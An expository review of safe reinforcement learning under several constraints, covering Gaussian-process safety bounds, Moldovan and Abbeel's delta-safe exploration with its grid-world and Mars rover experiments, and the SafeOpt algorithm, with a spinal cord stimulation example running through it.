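# Safe reinforcement learning under several criteria when actions change the environment

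## The problem and the concepts it needs

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error when some trials could do harm. A clinician setting up a spinal cord stimulator faces this problem. The device has many possible settings (which electrodes carry current, at what amplitude and frequency). Each setting brings the patient some benefit, such as a stronger grip, along with several possible harms, such as pain or unwanted muscle contractions. The clinician can learn how large these benefits and harms are for a given patient only by trying settings, and wants to do so without ever trying a harmful one. Each session may also change the patient as muscles strengthen and nerves adapt, so a setting that felt comfortable in the first week may feel different in the eighth.

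Much of the mathematics for the clinician's problem leaves out that last difficulty. In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) presented an algorithm called StageOpt, which they tested on a tetraplegic patient over ten weeks. They acknowledged that it assumes an environment that does not respond to the actions taken. For the trial, this meant assuming that the patient's condition and response to stimulation did not improve. They wrote that dropping the assumption would lead to "the multi-criteria safe reinforcement learning setting". They used the term in one sentence without defining it, so its parts need explaining.

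### The static problem and the dynamic one

Let x stand for a setting, D for the set of settings on offer and f(x) for the benefit. The safety functions g_1, …, g_n are quantities that must stay at or above thresholds h_1, …, h_n; a harm such as pain enters with its sign reversed, as comfort. The static problem is then:

maximise f(x) over x in D, subject to g_i(x) ≥ h_i for i = 1, …, n.

This looks like ordinary constrained optimisation, with two differences. The functions are unknown, and each trial gives only a noisy reading of them. The constraints also apply to every x the clinician tries, not only to the final answer. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) point out in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* that if the safety functions were known, one could simply exclude the unsafe settings. The setting is static because the clinician can try any option at any time, and trying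 it leaves the patient as before, so a measurement from week one is still valid in week eight.

The dynamic version uses a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition model that gives the next state. The next state can be random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) distinguish the MDP from simpler models by a single causal arrow from the action to the next state. The contextual bandit, in which each decision stands alone and only some background information varies, lacks that arrow. They think the bandit model is unlikely to fit a treatment that consists of many successive decisions for the same person.

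With states in the picture, the problem becomes:

choose a policy to maximise the expected sum of r(s_t, a_t), subject to g_i(s_t, a_t) ≥ h_i for every i and every step t.

Because the measurements are noisy, the usual guarantee is that all these inequalities hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) treats a version with one unknown safety function and a known transition model, and shows two difficulties that don't arise in the static problem. A safe state may be reachable only through unsafe ones, or it may be a trap from which every action leads somewhere unsafe. Because of such traps, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) had already proposed a safety criterion based on ergodicity, the property that every state can be reached from every other by some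 policy.

### Three kinds of change

In a standard Markov decision process (MDP), an action moves the system from one state to another while the transition model stays fixed. For example, a hard session leaves the patient tired, the patient recovers after two days of rest, and the same session would then have the same effect again.

The rules may also drift for reasons unrelated to the actions, as when an electrode corrodes or the patient falls ill. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of learning in changing environments, calls this passive non-stationarity. It calls the change active when the learner's own behaviour causes it, as when weeks of stimulation strengthen a muscle and the same amplitude then produces a stronger grip. Both can happen at once, and the review describes this hybrid case as the most representative of many real applications.

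Mistaking active change for passive change can do damage. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that does one task a day, either walking for a reward of 8 or running for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors and lowers the later returns of both gaits by a small factor. Suppose the loss is 5 per cent per run. A robot that always runs is ahead in total reward for the first ten days, but from the eleventh day on it is behind a robot that always walks. A method built for passive change would attribute the wear to outside causes and keep the robot running, because running still earns more on any given day. The clinical counterpart would be a program that raises the amplitude to compensate for a fading response when the high amplitudes are causing the fading.

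However, one can rewrite active change as movement between states under fixed rules. Suppose that comfort depends on the amplitude x and the patient's tolerance z, and that each session moves the tolerance to 0.9z + 0.1x. If only amplitude and comfort are recorded, the comfort function appears to shift from week to week in a way that depends on earlier sessions. Recording z as well reveals one fixed comfort function g(x, z) and one fixed transition rule, which together make an ordinary MDP. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* states that any MDP whose transitions and rewards vary over time has an equivalent with fixed rules, once the state includes the unobserved variable behind the variation. Gazi and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, the state can be the entire history of treatment, and the Markov property then holds automatically.

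The first drawback of this rewriting is that it makes the problem larger. With 20 settings and no patient state, there are 20 things to learn about. Adding three condition variables with ten levels each raises that to 20,000. Gazi and colleagues think that a state containing the whole history may be too large to use in practice.

A second drawback is that nobody can measure z directly. In a partially observable MDP, the learner sees only partial or noisy signs of the true state, so even a system with fixed rules produces data that look history-dependent and non-stationary. The clinician may then have to infer tolerance from comfort scores, even though the safety limits on those scores depend on tolerance.

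Chandak and colleagues observe that folding everything into one large process does not help methods that rely on revisiting states, because some states never recur. Their example is public health, where no one can return to past years. A patient who has regained some hand function is in a similar position. Defining safety as the ability to return to earlier states therefore suits this problem poorly, since a successful treatment is meant to be irreversible. Folding everything into one process also helps only if z follows a learnable rule. If change is arbitrary, the past carries no consistent signal about the future, however the state is defined.

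### Predicting safety at settings nobody has tried

Sui and colleagues, Berkenkamp and colleagues and Turchetta and colleagues all model the unknown safety functions with a Gaussian process (GP), a probability model over functions. It turns a handful of measurements into predictions at untried settings and attaches an uncertainty to each. The model treats the function's values at different settings as jointly normal random variables. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′, and so encodes how much a measurement at one setting reveals about another: a great deal for near neighbours, almost nothing for distant settings. Suppose the clinician has taken measurements y with noise variance σ², and the prior mean is zero. The prediction at a new setting x is then a normal distribution with

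mean μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y and variance s(x)² = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x).

K is the table of kernel values between the measured settings, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each measured setting, and I is the identity matrix. The confidence interval is μ(x) ± β s(x), where β sets the width (some papers write this multiplier as √β). In the simplest scheme, a setting counts as safe when, for every safety function, the lower end of the interval is at or above the threshold.

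In a small example, amplitude in milliamperes is the only variable, the comfort score has threshold 0, the kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²/2), the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and β = 2. The clinician knows beforehand that 2.0 mA is safe and measures a comfort of 1.5 there. The kernel value between 2.0 and 2.5 mA is 0.88, so the predicted mean at 2.5 mA is 0.88 × 1.5 / 1.01 = 1.31. The variance there is 1 − 0.88² / 1.01 = 0.23, which gives a standard deviation of 0.48 and a lower bound of 1.31 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.35. This bound is above 0, so the clinician may try 2.5 mA, and measures a comfort of 1.2.

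| Amplitude | Interval before any measurement | After measuring 2.0 mA | After measuring 2.5 mA as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 mA | −2.00 to 2.00 | 1.29 to 1.68 | 1.29 to 1.68 |
| 2.5 mA | −2.00 to 2.00 | 0.35 to 2.27 | 1.01 to 1.40 |
| 3.0 mA | −2.00 to 2.00 | −0.69 to 2.50 | 0.06 to 1.42 |

A setting of 3.0 mA is still off limits after one measurement but just permissible after two, although nobody has tried it. This depends heavily on the kernel, which encodes the clinician's assumption that comfort varies over distances of about 1 mA. If the clinician had assumed 0.25 mA instead, the first measurement would have left a lower bound of −1.78 at 2.5 mA, and the search would have needed much smaller steps.

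The same method can also take the patient's condition as an input. Berkenkamp and colleagues multiply the kernel over settings by a second kernel over the context, such as a robot's battery level, so that an old measurement counts most when both its setting and its context resemble the new case. They assume that the environment sets the context externally. Their method can therefore adjust to a low battery, but it does not plan for how its own choices will change the context, as stimulation changes tolerance.

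How far can one trust the interval? The proofs answer this with an assumption about the true function. Each kernel has an associated family of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of weighted sums of kernel-shaped bumps placed at different points. The RKHS norm measures roughly how much weight a function needs. A single bump of height 1.5 under the kernel above has norm 1.5, while a function that swings sharply between neighbouring settings needs large bumps of opposite sign and has a far larger norm. The proofs assume that the norm of each unknown function is at most some number B. Sui and colleagues then set

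β_t = B + σ √(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + log(1/δ))),

where γ_{t−1} is the largest amount of information that t − 1 measurements could yield about the function. With this choice the true function lies inside its interval at every setting and every step, all at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The function need not be a random draw from the GP. An adversary could pick it, as Berkenkamp and colleagues remark of their own version of the result, so long as its norm stays within the bound. But somebody has to choose B before the first measurement. With B = 2, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the first β comes to 2.28, and 2 of that is B.

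Many of the algorithms use a second limit, the Lipschitz constant L, which caps how fast a safety function can change with distance: |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L d(x, x′), where d measures the distance between settings. If comfort at 2.0 mA is at least 1.29 and cannot fall by more than 2 points per milliampere, then every setting from there up to about 2.64 mA is safe. Sui and colleagues note that L may be hard to estimate accurately in practice, in which case one can certify settings from the GP interval alone. The same kind of limit can apply to time. One standard assumption in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* is that the rules of the system change by at most a fixed amount per unit of time, so old measurements gradually become less informative.

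### Why safety needs a seed and some regularity

In the first column of the table, every interval runs from −2 to 2, so the model certifies no setting as safe. The method could start only because the clinician already knew that 2.0 mA was safe. The set of settings known to be safe at the start is called the safe seed, written S_0, and every method needs one. Without it, any setting a method tries first would be harmful under some safety function consistent with everything known so far. Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration "hopeless" unless it starts in a safe place.

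Safe learning needs a regularity assumption as well as a seed. Regularity (a kernel with a norm bound, a Lipschitz constant, or both) makes it possible to infer safety at other settings from a measurement at one. If the safety function could jump without limit, measurements at any number of settings would leave its value at the next one unknown, and the only policy certain to be safe would be to stay inside the seed.

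Even with both, a method may miss the best setting. If a band of painful amplitudes separates the seed from a second comfortable region, no safe method of this kind can cross it. The proofs therefore compare an algorithm with the best setting safely reachable from S_0 rather than the best setting overall.

In practice a seed can come from simulation, expert knowledge or, in medicine, well-studied therapies. In an MDP, a path inside the seed must also connect any two of its states. Turchetta and colleagues note that a single state satisfies this if some action leads back to it. This condition is harder to meet than it looks when the patient changes. In the static setting, a seed stays safe. Once the patient's condition is part of the state, "2.0 mA is safe" applies only at today's tolerance, and next month's tolerance may fall outside anything the clinician knew to be safe at the start.

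### What "multi-criteria" covers

In the simplest sense, "several criteria" means several safety functions. SafeOpt, the first algorithm in the line that led to StageOpt, had only one function and treated a setting as safe if its performance stayed above a minimum. Berkenkamp and colleagues found this unsuitable for robots, because an aggressive controller can perform well by tracking its target closely on average, yet still overshoot and break limits on its inputs. They gave each safety requirement its own function and required a setting to clear the threshold on all of them.

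The reward and the constraints may also be in different units. Sui and colleagues mention temperature and gripping force as an example. In their clinical setting, they measure comfort by asking the patient and usefulness by how well the patient grips. The formulation doesn't need to convert one into the other, because no improvement in grip can justify crossing the pain threshold.

The criteria can also differ in how strictly they bind. The limits so far have applied at each step. The older and more common form is the constrained MDP, an MDP with limits besides the reward. In its classical version, these limits apply to expected total costs. In the notation of *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each state-action pair has a cost c(s, a) between 0 and 1, a discount factor γ_c gives later costs less weight, and the policy must keep the expected discounted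 sum of costs below a threshold ξ. This form is popular partly because the constraint has the same mathematical form as the reward. It suits quantities that add up, such as the energy an electric car may use before it reaches a charger, an example from *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

A limit on expected total cost is less suitable for pain. If each painful session has a cost of 1, without discounting, and the expected total over a course of thirty sessions may be at most 0.5, then a policy under which every second patient suffers one painful session meets the limit. A per-step limit would forbid that policy. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the medical example of a maximum dose at each administration and rates such per-step limits as significantly harder to handle than cumulative ones. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*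 (2023) lists healthcare among the uses for which researchers require the limit to hold at every step, even during learning. It also studies an intermediate form, in which the total cost must stay under its limit in every run, not just on average.

With suitably chosen costs, a limit on the expected total cost also limits the probability of harm. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one, over a run of T + 1 states. If the expected total is at most zero and there is no discounting, then the expected number of unsafe states is at most δ, and so the probability of entering even one is at most δ. The converse does not hold, so the cost limit rules out some policies that satisfy the probability limit. For example, with δ = 0.05, a policy that leaves the safe set for ten steps in 5 runs out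 of 100 satisfies the probability limit, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, ten times what the cost limit allows.

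## 2012: Safety as the ability to return

Many algorithms that learn an unknown MDP explore by seeking out whatever they have seen least. R-MAX, for example, plans as if every poorly known action earned the highest possible reward, so the agent keeps heading for unfamiliar parts of the environment until it knows them. Such methods come with proofs that they learn efficiently. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) pointed out that nearly all of these proofs assume ergodicity, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. Under this assumption, the agent can recover from every bad step or, in their words, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually".

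Physical systems rarely allow this. A robot helicopter cannot take off again after a crash, and a skier who goes down into a valley without a lift cannot get back up. In such environments the proofs no longer apply, and an agent that seeks unfamiliar states will probably reach one it cannot leave. People learning to control a machine normally take precautions. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice helicopter pilot who barely lifts off, lands again at once, and for a long time flies low enough to land safely if the helicopter loses power. They wanted exploration algorithms to take similar precautions.

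Moldovan and Abbeel let the user choose how likely it must be that the agent can return. Requiring certainty would rule out almost every policy, because in most environments there is a tiny chance that an unlucky sequence of events breaks the system.

### δ-safe policies

The agent does not know the transition model. Moldovan and Abbeel describe what it does know by a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible transition models, or possible worlds. The agent starts in a home state s_0 and follows an outbound policy π_o. At a random recall time T (perhaps because fuel is running low) it stops exploring and switches to a return policy π_r. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r such that

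P(the agent gets back to s_0 after its recall at time T) ≥ δ.

This probability covers everything uncertain: which world the agent is in, the randomness of its moves within that world, and the moment of recall. The symbol δ, called the safety level, is now a probability of success, so a strict requirement has δ close to 1. In the last section, δ was a small probability of failure.

At each step, recall occurs with probability 1 − γ, where γ is just below 1. Moldovan and Abbeel used γ = 0.99 in small test environments, which gives the agent about 100 steps on average, and γ = 0.999 in a larger one, which gives it about 1,000. The method also works with a fixed deadline.

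The definition requires only that the agent can return, so a stimulation setting counts as safe even if it causes pain that wears off after an hour. Later work adopted a stricter definition of returnability, in which the path back may pass only through safe states.

### Three simpler definitions that fail

Whether a state or action is safe can depend on the rest of the policy. Some earlier methods for linear systems instead defined safety by listing the safe states and actions and forbidding the rest. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state B. One then alternates between two harmless actions and is safe at level 0.8. The other repeats a third action, c, and is certain to end in a state with no exit. The safety of B therefore depends on what the agent does there and how often. If each use of c carried a one-in-ten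 risk of the dead end, the probability of return would be 0.9 after one use and 0.48 after seven. Banning c would prevent the disaster but would also rule out a policy that needs it just once.

Another candidate definition checks each possible world separately and requires only that a return policy exist in each. The counter-example has two equally likely worlds. The agent can go from the start to B in both, but the way back leads through state U in one and state L in the other. Since a return policy exists in each world, this definition gives a return probability of 1. But the agent does not know which world it is in and must commit to one policy, so it may take the wrong way back. The definition of δ-safety therefore fixes a single return policy before averaging over worlds.

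The most tempting simplification replaces the whole belief by the average transition model. Some earlier methods for safe exploration judged safety by a best estimate of this kind. Suppose that the agent has stepped into a side passage and the way back is open with probability 0.8. If it is blocked, it stays blocked, and every attempt leaves the agent where it was. The true return probability is 0.8. In the average model, however, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 regardless of how earlier attempts went, so the agent can simply retry:

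0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2² × 0.8 + … = 1.

Averaging has turned a lasting fact about the world, which the agent happens not to know, into fresh luck at every step.

### Why the exact problem is intractable

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems for which none is known. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this using 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a formula such as (x or y or not z) and (not x or z or w), where every clause has three terms.

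The proof turns the formula into a map. The clauses lie one after another between a far state S and the home state D, and each clause offers three states, one per term. The agent can leave a state only if that state's term is true in the actual world. The belief gives every assignment of true and false to the variables the same probability. If the policy is to go from D to S and wait there, the agent has to cross every clause to get home after recall, which it can do only if each clause contains at least one true term. The agent therefore has some chance of getting home exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. With k variables that chance may be as small as 1 in 2^k, but any method that could quickly tell it from zero could also solve 3SAT quickly.

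The problem is hard because the transition model is unknown. In an earlier workshop paper with the same title, Moldovan and Abbeel showed that the problem becomes an ordinary linear program once the transition probabilities are known. They also compared the general case to a partially observable MDP. The comparison fits because the true transition model acts as a part of the state that the agent cannot see.

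### A tractable lower bound

Their way around the hardness result is to use the average model after all, but with a penalty that makes up for its optimism. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a in a given world, and let p(s′ | s, a) be its average over the belief. For any fixed policy there is an exact correction. One adds to the reward of each state and action the quantity

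Σ_{s′} E[(P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) V(s′)],

where E averages over worlds and V(s′) is the expected total reward from s′ onwards in the world in question. With this addition, the average model gives exactly the same expected total as the full belief. The correction is negative when the agent tends to land in a state in just those worlds where that state is a bad place to be, as with the blocked passage.

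V depends on the policy, which is not yet known. In the workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel considered alternating between the two, computing V for the current policy, then a new policy, then V again. In general this does not converge, and it can cycle among arbitrarily bad policies. Taking smaller and smaller steps prevents the cycling but makes the number of iterations hard to control.

The 2012 paper takes the worst case instead. If V is a probability of getting home, it lies between 0 and 1, so the product (P − p)V can never be lower than the smaller of 0 and P − p. This gives a correction that no longer depends on the policy:

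σ(s, a) = Σ_{s′} E[min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a))].

This σ is a penalty, unrelated to the measurement noise in the last section. Moldovan and Abbeel state in Theorem 2 that, when total expected reward lies between 0 and 1 in every possible world, the average model with σ added to its rewards never overestimates the true expected total. The theorem in the eight-page conference version has max where it should have min, which would turn the penalty into a bonus. The algorithm listing correctly uses min.

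They apply the theorem once to the return journey and once to the outbound one, and the problem then splits into two steps.

1. Find the best return policy in the average model, where reaching home earns 1 and ends the journey, and every action on the way adds its (negative) σ. The resulting value v(s) is a lower bound on the probability of getting home from s.
2. Find the outbound policy that maximises the expected sum of γ^t (r + ξ), where r is the ordinary reward and ξ is the exploration bonus, subject to

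E[Σ_t γ^t ((1 − γ) v(s_t) + γ σ(s_t, a_t))] ≥ δ.

The factor (1 − γ)γ^t is the probability that recall comes at time step t, so the first term in the constraint is the bound on getting home from the agent's state at recall. The second term penalizes uncertainty about where the outbound moves lead. Step one is a standard MDP and step two is a constrained MDP with a limit on an expected sum. Linear programming solves both.

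The solution of step two usually randomizes between actions, and Moldovan and Abbeel found that an agent following it sometimes wandered aimlessly. Their agent therefore picks the action with the best safety value among those the solution allows. It takes one step, updates its belief with what it sees, and plans again from its new position. It repeats this until no exploration bonus is left.

For the passage that is open with probability 0.8, there are two possible outcomes of trying to go back. The probability of reaching home is 1 if the way is open and 0 if it is blocked, with average 0.8. It falls short of the average only in the blocked case, by 0.8, which contributes −0.8 × 0.2 = −0.16. The probability of staying put has average 0.2 and falls short of it only in the open case, which contributes −0.2 × 0.8 = −0.16 as well. Together

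σ = −2(0.8)(0.2) = −0.32, and v = −0.32 + 0.8 + 0.2v, so v = 0.6.

The bound of 0.6 is safely below the true value of 0.8, whereas the average model alone gave 1.0. An exact correction of −0.16 would have given v = 0.8. The other −0.16 comes from the worst-case step, which penalises uncertainty about reaching home even though home is worth the same in every world.

In this example, the bound gives a failure probability of 0.4, when the true probability is 0.2. Moldovan and Abbeel note the same factor of two in their experiments. It holds for any probability q that a passage is open, because the formula gives v = 1 − 2(1 − q). Several uncertain passages in a row loosen the bound further, because each one subtracts another 2(1 − q). With two independent passages at 0.8, the bound on the probability of return is 0.2, while the true value is 0.64. With three, the bound drops below zero and is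 useless, though the agent would return about half the time. The method works best when the agent can resolve most of its uncertainty by observing before it moves.

### Grid worlds

In the first experiments, the agent has that opportunity. Each square of a grid has a height from 1 to 5, and the agent considers all five equally likely for any square it has not seen. It can move down any drop but climb only one level at a time. On entering a square, it sees the exact heights of all the squares around it. The comparison method is a version of R-MAX whose exploration bonus grows with the number of unknown squares that a move would reveal.

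In one grid, the safe explorer uncovers the whole map by avoiding moves that it cannot undo, while the R-MAX agent gets stuck before seeing everything. Another grid shows that the constraint does not rule out a move permanently. A step to the south-east looks unsafe at first because the agent knows of no way back, but after seeing more of the map it finds one and reclassifies the step as safe. The R-MAX agent moves greedily and makes a risky second move without getting trapped, but its third move traps it.

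A third grid nearly reproduces the passage example. A step east is reversible unless one unknown square has one particular height out of five, so the true return probability is 0.8. With δ = 1 the agent does not step east, although the exploration bonuses are much higher there. It takes the step only when δ is 0.6 or lower, as the calculation above predicts.

Moldovan and Abbeel also tested randomly generated grids, from 10 by 10 up to 40 by 40 squares, with some squares turned into walls to vary how far the grid was from ergodic. They ran 1,000 trials at the smallest size and 20 at the largest. Adding the safety constraint increased the fraction of the grid that the agent uncovered. Explorers without the constraint optimise as though they could never get trapped, and an agent stuck in a pit discovers little more. Moldovan and Abbeel call the result "somewhat counter intuitive", since a constraint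 can only shrink the choice of policies.

### The Mars simulation

The larger experiment simulates a rover like the Mars Science Laboratory on real Martian terrain, 2 km by 1 km. Signals between Earth and Mars take 16.6 minutes, during which the rover could cover about 20 metres, so it has to do some of its own navigation. Moldovan and Abbeel divided the area into a 50 by 100 grid of 20-metre squares. The rover can go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but can climb only 5 degrees without slipping, so it can easily enter a crater that it cannot leave. Its initial belief about the heights comes from orbital images. It then measures the terrain from a distance, with less accuracy at greater distances.

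Each run lasted 15,000 steps. The measure of success was the reduction in entropy, meaning how much less uncertain the height map was at the end than at the beginning.

| Setting | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe exploration, δ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 ± 1.47 |
| Safe exploration, δ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 ± 7.14 |
| Safe exploration, δ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 ± 3.19 |
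| Average model without σ, δ = 0.98 | as poor as with no constraint | 2.55 ± 0.42 |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.62 ± 0.26 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. Even the strictest setting more than doubled the unconstrained rover's exploration result, and the loosest multiplied it by eleven. A level of δ = 1 was no longer possible. The run without σ supports the case against the average model, because the rover had a nominal safety level of 0.98 and still explored no better than one with no constraint.

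Lowering δ from 0.98 to 0.70 improved exploration greatly, but removing the constraint gave the worst result, so loosening it must start to hurt exploration at some level below 0.70. Moldovan and Abbeel report no results between 0.70 and zero. For each level, they give one entropy figure from one area and do not say how often the rover became trapped. The simulation is therefore good evidence that the constraint helps exploration, but it does not test whether the return probabilities are accurate.

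### Several constraints at once

Getting home eventually is only one of the criteria that the framework can express. Moldovan and Abbeel list three others:

- The agent can get home within a fixed number of steps.
- The probability of leaving a predefined safe set stays below 1 − δ.
- The expected total reward stays above a minimum.

The workshop paper gives examples of uses for such criteria. A robot crawling through earthquake rubble must not get stuck. A chemical plant may experiment with its process as long as revenue still covers expenses. A helicopter should stay within ranges of pitch, roll and speed from which experienced pilots say it would land safely if its controls shut down. In the same paper, Moldovan and Abbeel describe safe exploration as "necessarily a multi-objective optimization problem", because the agent optimises what it learns while constraining another quantity.

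Any number of these constraints can apply together, each with its own required probability. A clinician could require a 0.95 probability of being able to restore the patient's starting condition and a 0.99 probability of staying within a tolerable range of sensation. The agent would then satisfy both with probability at least 0.94, since the two chances of failure add up to at most 0.06.

Unlike the safety functions of the last section, this framework requires someone to specify the safe set in advance, and the agent is uncertain only about where its actions lead. The clinician, however, does not know beforehand which settings will hurt. One could represent this as uncertainty about whether a setting leads to a state labelled "pain", but the framework has no ready-made way to learn a threshold from graded comfort scores.

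### Objections and possible replies

The most common complaint about the method is its computing time. Turchetta and colleagues object that it has to solve a large linear program at every step, which they call demanding even for small state spaces. In the Mars grid, with eight directions of movement, the program has about 40,000 variables, and 15,000 steps at 5.86 seconds each add up to about 24 hours of planning. This hardly matters for the rover, which takes about 15 minutes to cross one square, but the method would be too slow for a robot that has to react several times a second. Turchetta and colleagues' own algorithm, SafeMDP, needs less computation because it treats return paths separately from the safety function.

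Growth in the number of states is a harder problem. The clinical example in the last section has 20,000 combinations of setting and condition, which makes it about half the size of the Mars program. Two more condition variables with ten levels each would raise the number of combinations to two million. Other approaches have the same difficulty. For example, the method in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) runs in time polynomial in the number of states and actions, but the number of states on the edge of its safe set still grows exponentially with the dimension of the state space.

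A second objection is that the 2012 approach ignores how nearby states usually have similar levels of safety. Wachi, Sui and colleagues (2018) make this criticism in *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes*, though they grant that the 2012 approach is more general than theirs. If a rover slips badly in one spot, it will probably slip a metre away too, so a method that uses this similarity can infer the safety of places it has not visited and needs less exploration.

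Moldovan and Abbeel's framework allows beliefs in which transition probabilities are correlated in any way, and they consider such correlations usually necessary for safe exploration. Their grid-world experiments already include some, since the agent learns about every move into or out of a square by seeing its height. The belief treats the heights of different squares as independent, but a Gaussian process could correlate them without changing the algorithm. The benefit would be limited because σ is computed separately for each state and action. If two passages are each open with probability 0.8 and are always open or blocked together, the true return probability is 0.8, but the bound is still 0.2, the same as for independent passages. Correlation would help the agent learn faster from what it sees, but it wouldn't make the plan less pessimistic.

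Wachi and colleagues also find the exploration bonus inefficient, because it gives the same extra reward for every unvisited state. That is only one possible choice, since the framework accepts any bonus. The Mars rover's bonus varied with how uncertain each height was and how far away it was. But it did not include how much reward a newly opened region might bring in the long run, which Wachi and colleagues wanted to add.

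Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) point out in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* that the framework cannot guarantee that the agent will explore everything it safely could. Because the bound is pessimistic, it can rule out a move that meets the chosen safety level, and the agent will never make that move if it cannot resolve the uncertainty by observing from somewhere safer. Moldovan and Abbeel call their method "potentially suboptimal" for this reason. They argue that ordinary exploration methods are not optimal either, and that the guarantees of those methods fail in environments with traps.

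The safety guarantee also weakens over a long run. Each new plan takes the current state as s_0, so home moves with the agent. With δ = 1 this does no harm, because an agent that can undo every move can retrace its whole route. With δ = 0.98, each new plan may add a 2 per cent risk. In the worst case, if fifty successive moves each used the full allowance and the risks were independent, the chance of avoiding a trap would be 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, warn about step-by-step guarantees in general, because a sufficiently long run will contain a dangerous action if safety is only highly probable at each step. They require a single probability that covers the entire run.

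Roderick and colleagues nevertheless credit Moldovan and Abbeel with the only earlier work they know of that handles transitions that are both unknown and random. They object that the agent must know in advance how the observable features of a state determine what its actions will do. In the Mars simulation, the agent knows that the rover can climb slopes of up to 5 degrees and descend slopes of up to 45, so it can tell whether a move is possible by measuring the slope. The general framework does not require such a rule, but without some link between what the agent can observe from a safe place and what would happen elsewhere, the agent could learn about a move only by making it. Engineers can write the rover's rule from the vehicle's specifications, but a rule for a patient would have to predict from today's examination how the next course of stimulation will change the nerves and muscles.

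## 2015–2018: Safe optimisation in an environment that does not change

Moldovan and Abbeel's framework offers no ready-made way to learn which settings are unsafe. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) studied this problem alone, in a static environment, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. They accepted that safe exploration in an MDP is the more general problem, but they thought this generality had drawbacks: a safe policy may not exist, the algorithms are far more complex, and nobody had proved that they converge. Leaving out state transitions let them offer a simpler algorithm, SafeOpt, with stronger guarantees.

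### How SafeOpt picks the next setting

SafeOpt works with a single unknown function f, which measures both benefit and safety. The algorithm looks for the highest value of f and may only try settings where f(x) ≥ h. For every setting, a Gaussian process supplies a confidence interval with lower end ℓ(x) and upper end u(x). SafeOpt intersects each new interval with the previous one, so the intervals can only shrink. It then sorts the settings into three sets, which may overlap:

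- The safe set S contains every setting x′ that has a neighbour x, already in the safe set, with ℓ(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ h. Even if f is as low as possible at x and falls as fast as the Lipschitz constant L allows, x′ is still safe.
- The expanders G are the safe settings x for which u(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside the safe set. If f turned out to be as high as possible at x, then x′ would become safe too.
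- The candidate maximisers M are the safe settings whose upper end u(x) is at least as high as the best lower end anywhere in the safe set. Any of them could still be the best.

SafeOpt tries whichever setting in G or M has the widest interval. Here is an example with threshold 0 and L = 2 per milliampere, so that half a milliampere costs one point of certainty:

| Amplitude | Interval for f | Status |
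|---|---|---|
| 1.5 mA | 0.9 to 1.2 | Safe, but of no further interest |
| 2.0 mA | 1.3 to 1.6 | Candidate maximiser |
| 2.5 mA | 1.1 to 1.5 | Candidate maximiser |
| 3.0 mA | 0.2 to 1.2 | Expander |
| 3.5 mA | Not yet narrowed | Not certified |

The setting of 3.0 mA cannot be the best, because its value is at most 1.2 and the value at 2.0 mA is at least 1.3. SafeOpt still tests 3.0 mA because its interval is the widest and a value of 1.0 or more there would certify 3.5 mA as safe. If the readings lower the upper bound at 3.0 mA below 1.0, that setting is no longer an expander and SafeOpt tests 2.5 mA next.

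A simpler rule, which Sui and colleagues tested under the name Safe-UCB, is to try the safe setting with the highest upper end. In the table, it would pick 2.0 mA and never try 3.0 mA, so it would miss any higher peak that lies beyond. Their simulations used 100 random functions on a 50 by 50 grid, with 100 different safe seeds for each function and 100 trials per run. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck in this way because it ignored unrewarding points at the edge of the safe region, and on average SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable value.

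The best reachable value is the highest value of f in the ε-reachable set, where ε is the precision to which measurements can establish f. To build this set, one starts from the seed S_0, adds every x′ that has a neighbour x in the set with f(x) − ε − L d(x, x′) ≥ h, and repeats the step until nothing more qualifies. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting SafeOpt tries is safe and, after a finite number of trials, the setting whose interval has the highest lower end is within ε of the best in the ε-reachable set. In the proof, the intervals in G and M keep shrinking as long as the safe set does not grow. Once all of them are narrower than ε, either a new setting qualifies as safe or there is none left to add.

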